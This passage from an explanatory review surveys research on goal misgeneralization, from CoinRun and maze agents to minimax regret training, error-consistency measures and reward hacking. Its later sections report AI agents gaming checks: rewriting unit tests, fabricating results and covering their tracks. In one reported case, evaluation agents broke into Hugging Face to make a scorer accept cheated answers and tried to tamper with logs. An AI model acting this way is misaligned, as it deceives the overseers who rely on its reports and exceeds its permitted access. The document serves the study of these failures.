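The 2% result came from separate agents that had met moved coins during training. It shows that slightly more varied training produces a different agent, but it is little evidence of how quickly the original CoinRun agent could change, and so of whether that agent was like D. To test that, researchers would have to continue training the finished agent on moved coins and compare its progress with that of a new one.

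### Wrong goal or failure to see

The agent may not recognize a coin in the middle of a level, in which case it arguably has a fault of perception rather than a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and also made the coin invisible. The original agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, which suggests that it had only hit moved coins by chance. However, this result doesn't show whether the agent failed to recognize the coins or recognized them but did not seek them.

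Koch and Langosco looked for an answer in other researchers' published CoinRun network, which failed in the same way. With the coin in its usual place, one feature appeared to detect coins. Once the coin moved, several features responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws or colored ground, and none picked out coins regardless of context. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive". Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the tools they used, commented that a moved coin might activate the relevant feature less, or that the feature might have less weight in the critic's estimate, and thought it was probably a mixture. Weaker activation would support the perceptual explanation, while lower weight would better fit a wrong goal.

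Clearer evidence comes from a maze agent that the same team trained to find cheese in the top right-hand corner. When the cheese moved, the agent often went to the corner anyway. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the agent's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often draw the agent toward a chosen spot by raising a single activation.

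This network represented the moved cheese and could act on it, so a failure to see the cheese cannot fully explain its trips to the corner. It went to the cheese in about 71% of the roughly 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and its choice depended partly on how close the cheese was. Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent had several goals and that the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

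The perceptual objection is also weak for Keys and Chests, where the objects looked the same in the test as in training and only their numbers changed. It remains open for CoinRun, and Shah and colleagues' definition does not resolve it, because an agent that could learn to recognize moved coins after training on a few extra levels would still meet their conditions for goal misgeneralization.

### Correct feedback and misspecification

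Misspecification can also lead a system to pursue something its designers did not want, but the system then scores well on the reward they wrote. Koch and colleagues point out that in goal misgeneralization the system scores badly on that reward because it is pursuing something else. The CoinRun agent, for example, missed out on reward every time it missed a coin.

Shah and colleagues show that correct feedback can fit more than one goal. In their example, an assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. She dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant looks for any weights that reproduce her choices, and happens to find +1, −5 and +2. The past choice below is from their example, with prices in arbitrary units, and the new one is invented.

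| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| *Past choice:* price 7, nonstop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| *New choice:* price 3, nonstop, day | −3 | 3 |
| Price 9, nonstop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights favor the first flight in the past choice, so the assistant appears to work perfectly. When offered the new pair, it books the expensive night flight. Alice gave it no false information, but her past options had never included two nonstop flights at once, so her choices did not reveal what she thought about price or night travel. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere, then training that can produce any robustly capable agent may produce one that misgeneralizes.

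It can be hard to tell whether feedback from human raters was correct. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training had contained few harmful requests, and it had learned to give informative answers to everything. But the instructions for its human raters put helpfulness first, so the raters might have rewarded that answer. One of the model's developers guessed that they would have disagreed with one another. *More Examples of Goal Misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied Shah and colleagues' paper, suggests considering whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the advice was a case of goal misgeneralization; otherwise, the specification was at fault.

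Neither definition requires a mesa-optimizer, because both depend only on what a system does, or could do after some tuning.

### How common the failure is

Shah and colleagues wrote that they had designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. In the comments on the accompanying post, Shah described how much work the examples had taken. The anti-expert and InstructGPT cases needed no adjustment, and the arithmetic example worked immediately. The monster game took a lot of tinkering. The agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields until the researchers made the monsters faster.

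Other attempts to produce goal misgeneralization failed. The team suspected that a language model used to summarizing news might invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make things up, but its behavior was generally strange and did not look like competent pursuit of a goal.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization weak, given how common distributional shift is. It also argued that a wrong goal will often make a system visibly incompetent in real settings, so developers are unlikely to deploy it. This is less reassuring if the wrong goal causes problems only in situations the developers did not test.

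How often goal misgeneralization occurs is hard to estimate from a few agents, even on a single task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. Shah and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach, which is to vary many of the features that stayed fixed in training and measure what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization.

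## Testing the distinction on newer agents and language models (2023–2026)

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain how making a system more competent, the usual engineering response to failures in new situations, can backfire when the system's goal is wrong. They describe an agent that plans with two learned models. The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts which state will follow an action, and the reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts how much reward a state will bring. The agent uses the transition model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then picks the sequence that the reward model scores highest.

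Suppose the parcel robot works this way, with a reward model that gives high scores to parcels under a red lamp and a transition model that covers only dry floors. Practice on wet floors would stop it from skidding. But if the lamp hangs above a fire exit, the robot would then block the exit with parcels it used to drop on the way.

Mikulik had already argued that robust capabilities are good only to the extent that the goal is robust too. In Ngo and colleagues' example, the two failures can come from separate parts of an agent, so repairing one part does not repair the other. Many agents are a single network with no separate reward model, and Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how far such networks plan toward goals. They show that better planning can make the outcome worse, but not how often it does.

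### Minimax regret

A remedy for goal misgeneralization therefore has to change what the agent learns to pursue. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a remedy that changes which situations the agent trains on. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from that of going to the corner, which they call a proxy goal.

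Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, 1% of the training mazes distinguish the two goals by placing the cheese outside the corner, and training may stop at any policy within a tolerance of 0.02 of the best possible average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in 1% of mazes, or 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. If every maze after training has the cheese elsewhere, the mouse may earn nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than the tolerance. They do not prove that training will produce such a mouse.

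Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward in a maze and what the agent's policy π earns there. If θ is the maze and V is the expected reward,

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across the available mazes. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret near 1 in some mazes, so its worst-case regret is far above the tolerance of 0.02, however rare those mazes are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within the tolerance also comes within the tolerance of the best possible reward on any mix of the available mazes. Concentrating on the mazes with the lowest reward would not work as well, because some may be impossible to solve. Regret in an impossible maze is zero, since no policy could do better.

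In practice, a second program called an adversary stores mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The simpler of the two adversaries tested only reuses mazes from the original mix, while the other, ACCEL, also edits them at random. The researchers compared both with standard training in three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

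With standard training, agents in two of the games pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game, 1% was enough. The adversaries usually picked out the rare distinguishing levels and trained the agents on them more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals.

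The exception was a version of Keys and Chests in which training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests and test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The adversary estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average score on a level from its best score so far on that level. With so few chests, the agent rarely did well on a distinguishing level even by luck, so its best score was low and the estimated regret was small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. When the researchers instead calculated the best possible score exactly, ACCEL was very robust in all three games, even at 0.001%. Correcting the wrong goal therefore depended on a capability of the adversary, which had to estimate accurately how well a competent agent would do.

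The method also assumes that designers can train the agent in distinguishing situations and that the reward is correct in those situations. If the original mix contains no such situations, the adversary has to create them. ACCEL could do this when it could edit an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Minimax regret treats training as a single process, but developers often train a system on several tasks in turn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how the whole sequence affects what an agent pursues. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents were trained on one goal, and others had a second stage with a different goal. The main analysis covered 108 such agents.

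The researchers then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, testing 276 pairs in 100 mazes each. Training had not rewarded any consistent ranking of these objects. To look for one, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This shows that the agents' preferences were fairly coherent in unfamiliar mazes. Because the scores came from the agents' own choices, the result does not measure how well anyone could predict those preferences from training alone.

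Shape usually influenced these choices more than color, whereas Koch and colleagues' maze agent had seemed to prefer color. Agents also tended to keep valuing features of their first-stage goal, such as red, after a second stage in which the goal lacked those features. If both goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

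Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences from training, latent policy gradients, replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers that determine how much the agent values each color and shape. For each stage of training, the method adjusts these numbers in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. A table of fitted constants, the same for all agents, controls how fast each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects another.

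In a simplified version with invented numbers, all features are learned equally fast and do not affect one another, every value starts at zero, and training continues until the goal's color and shape have a combined value of 4.

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

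When the second stage begins, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training adds the remaining 2, split equally between its color and shape. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The resulting agent would value a red ring at 2 and a black ring at 1. In mazes where it reached one of them, it would choose the red ring about 73% of the time, even though the second stage rewarded only a black object.

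The full method, fitted across 298 agents, predicted their choices better than a version that considered only the last stage. It also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents when its constants were fitted only to one-stage agents. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounted for relatively little of the variation. Brown and Young used one kind of network in one kind of maze and trained each agent with a single random seed. Their results make it plausible that a system's earlier training affects its goals in predictable ways, but they have not tested this on language models, which go through many more training stages.

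### Language models that sometimes succeed

With language models, researchers outside the developing company rarely know exactly what was in the training data, so they can't easily tell which situations are new to the model. One alternative is to test whether a model stays competent when the wording or details of a task change slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 prompts that most people would find easy, grouped into families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

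The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They scored 100% on a lenient measure that allowed several tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all versions. Some of this drop comes from requiring repeated success, since a model that succeeds on 97% of independent tries will succeed four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The scores are also weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues based each family on a prompt that at least one model had already answered incorrectly.

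These failures do not fit easily into either of the 2022 categories. A model that usually counts the mugs correctly has the capability by Shah and colleagues' definition, but does not use it reliably. An occasional wrong count is not evidence that the model is pursuing another goal. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which also points to mistakes rather than unintended goals.

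### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* offers a way to measure this kind of unreliability. It divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer to a question, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

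For programming tasks, the paper scores each attempt by which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) it passes. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The table applies these formulas to three invented models, each given ten tests.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
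| F fails the same test every time and passes the rest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| G passes each test in 90% of attempts | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| H passes each test in 50% of attempts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

F and G make the same number of errors, but only F's are predictable. G does better than H on every test but has higher error-incoherence, because the measure depends only on the composition of the error, not its size.

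The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models released in 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt. Across the tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

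The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it through long sequences of steps. They expected failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

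In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the smaller networks were biased because they lacked ability, which is not evidence about their goals. He added that a model with almost no error could still have high error-incoherence, as G does to a lesser degree. One of the Anthropic paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The authors later revised their blog post about the paper, but one of them defended its main conclusion. He argued that a model is less likely to pursue an unwanted goal steadily over time if its deviations from its training goal vary between attempts.

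David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's post, connected the measure to goal misgeneralization. If capabilities carry over to new situations better than goals do, a system should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the right. Mostly inconsistent failures would then be evidence that goals carry over at least as well as capabilities. Johnston considered the paper's evidence for this extremely weak. RobertM replied that a deceptive model could behave well whenever researchers were measuring it, so its goal would not appear in the data.

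The finding about long reasoning is also hard to interpret, because models reason for longer on harder questions. The researchers therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found that the longer ones were still less consistent, with similar accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may support only a few of a question's possible answers, while longer arguments can support more. If so, the difference in consistency would come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

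Bias and variance therefore do not correspond to goal failures and capability failures. F may always fail the same test because it has never learned how leap years work, which is a consistent capability failure. A programming agent that repaired the code in half its attempts and competently rewrote the tests in the other half would have high variance, even though rewriting the tests serves an unintended goal. The measure is more useful for choosing a remedy. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. Averaging would help G but not F. It is often impractical for agents because their actions may be impossible to undo.

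### When the training reward is exploitable

Rewriting the tests is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. Ngo and colleagues describe another case, in which human raters rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The claw learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. This is misspecification, because the feedback itself was wrong.

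Reward hacking may also affect behavior that training never rewarded. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported "natural emergent misalignment": language models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own training environments became misaligned more broadly. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up on this work. Their models showed low rates of misalignment on every test except Frame Colleague, and the error bars were fairly wide.

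The hacking itself is not goal misgeneralization by either of the 2022 definitions. Koch and colleagues' definition requires low reward, and a successful hack earns high reward. The broader misbehavior is harder to classify. A model that frames a colleague is presumably capable of not doing so, and training may never have rewarded anything similar, so the behavior resembles goal misgeneralization. But Shah and colleagues applied that term only when the training feedback was correct, and here the model generalized from incorrect feedback in a way nobody intended. Their definition also requires behavior consistent with some other goal, and misconduct that is rare on most tests is weak evidence of one.

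Researchers can separate the two causes by changing the instructions but not the reward. If the training prompt explicitly asks the model to hack, the reward no longer conflicts with the instructions. Researchers call this inoculation prompting because they hope it will stop the model from learning to misbehave more generally. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, the prompt that asked for hacking produced the highest average rate of misalignment. A reader noted that this seemed to conflict with Anthropic's results, but doubted that the data were precise enough to support a conclusion.

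### Classifying real incidents

Outside experiments, investigators see an agent's behavior first and must then work out its cause. In May 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or covering their tracks. Not all of these were necessarily failures of goal robustness. An agent might fabricate a result because it was unable to do the task, in which case a capability failure led to competent deception.

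In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarized the agents' efforts as a several-day attempt to make the scorer accept cheated answers, which included trying to tamper with logs.

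The agents appear to have competently pursued acceptance by the scorer, when the evaluation's designers wanted them to solve the tasks. Incompetence is a poor explanation because about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board and kept working toward the same end for days. Some may have misunderstood what the evaluation allowed, but that would not easily explain the attempts to tamper with logs.

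Either misspecification or goal misgeneralization could have produced that goal. It would be misspecification if the scorers used in training had flaws and gave full reward to some cheated answers. If the scorers were sound, agents could get an answer accepted only by solving the task. They could still have learned to seek acceptance, because this worked as well as the intended goal until they met a scorer they thought they could deceive, and that would be goal misgeneralization. Agents with either training history could have behaved the same way in July.

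*The Hot Mess of AI* expresses the same difficulty as a sum:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first term is the model's average deviation from its training objective, and the second is the training objective's deviation from what the designers intended. The model's behavior reveals only the total. To separate the terms, investigators would need to search the training records for cheated answers that earned reward, or fix the flaws in the scorers, retrain a similar model, and see whether it still cheats. Both require access to training data or systems that normally only the developer has.
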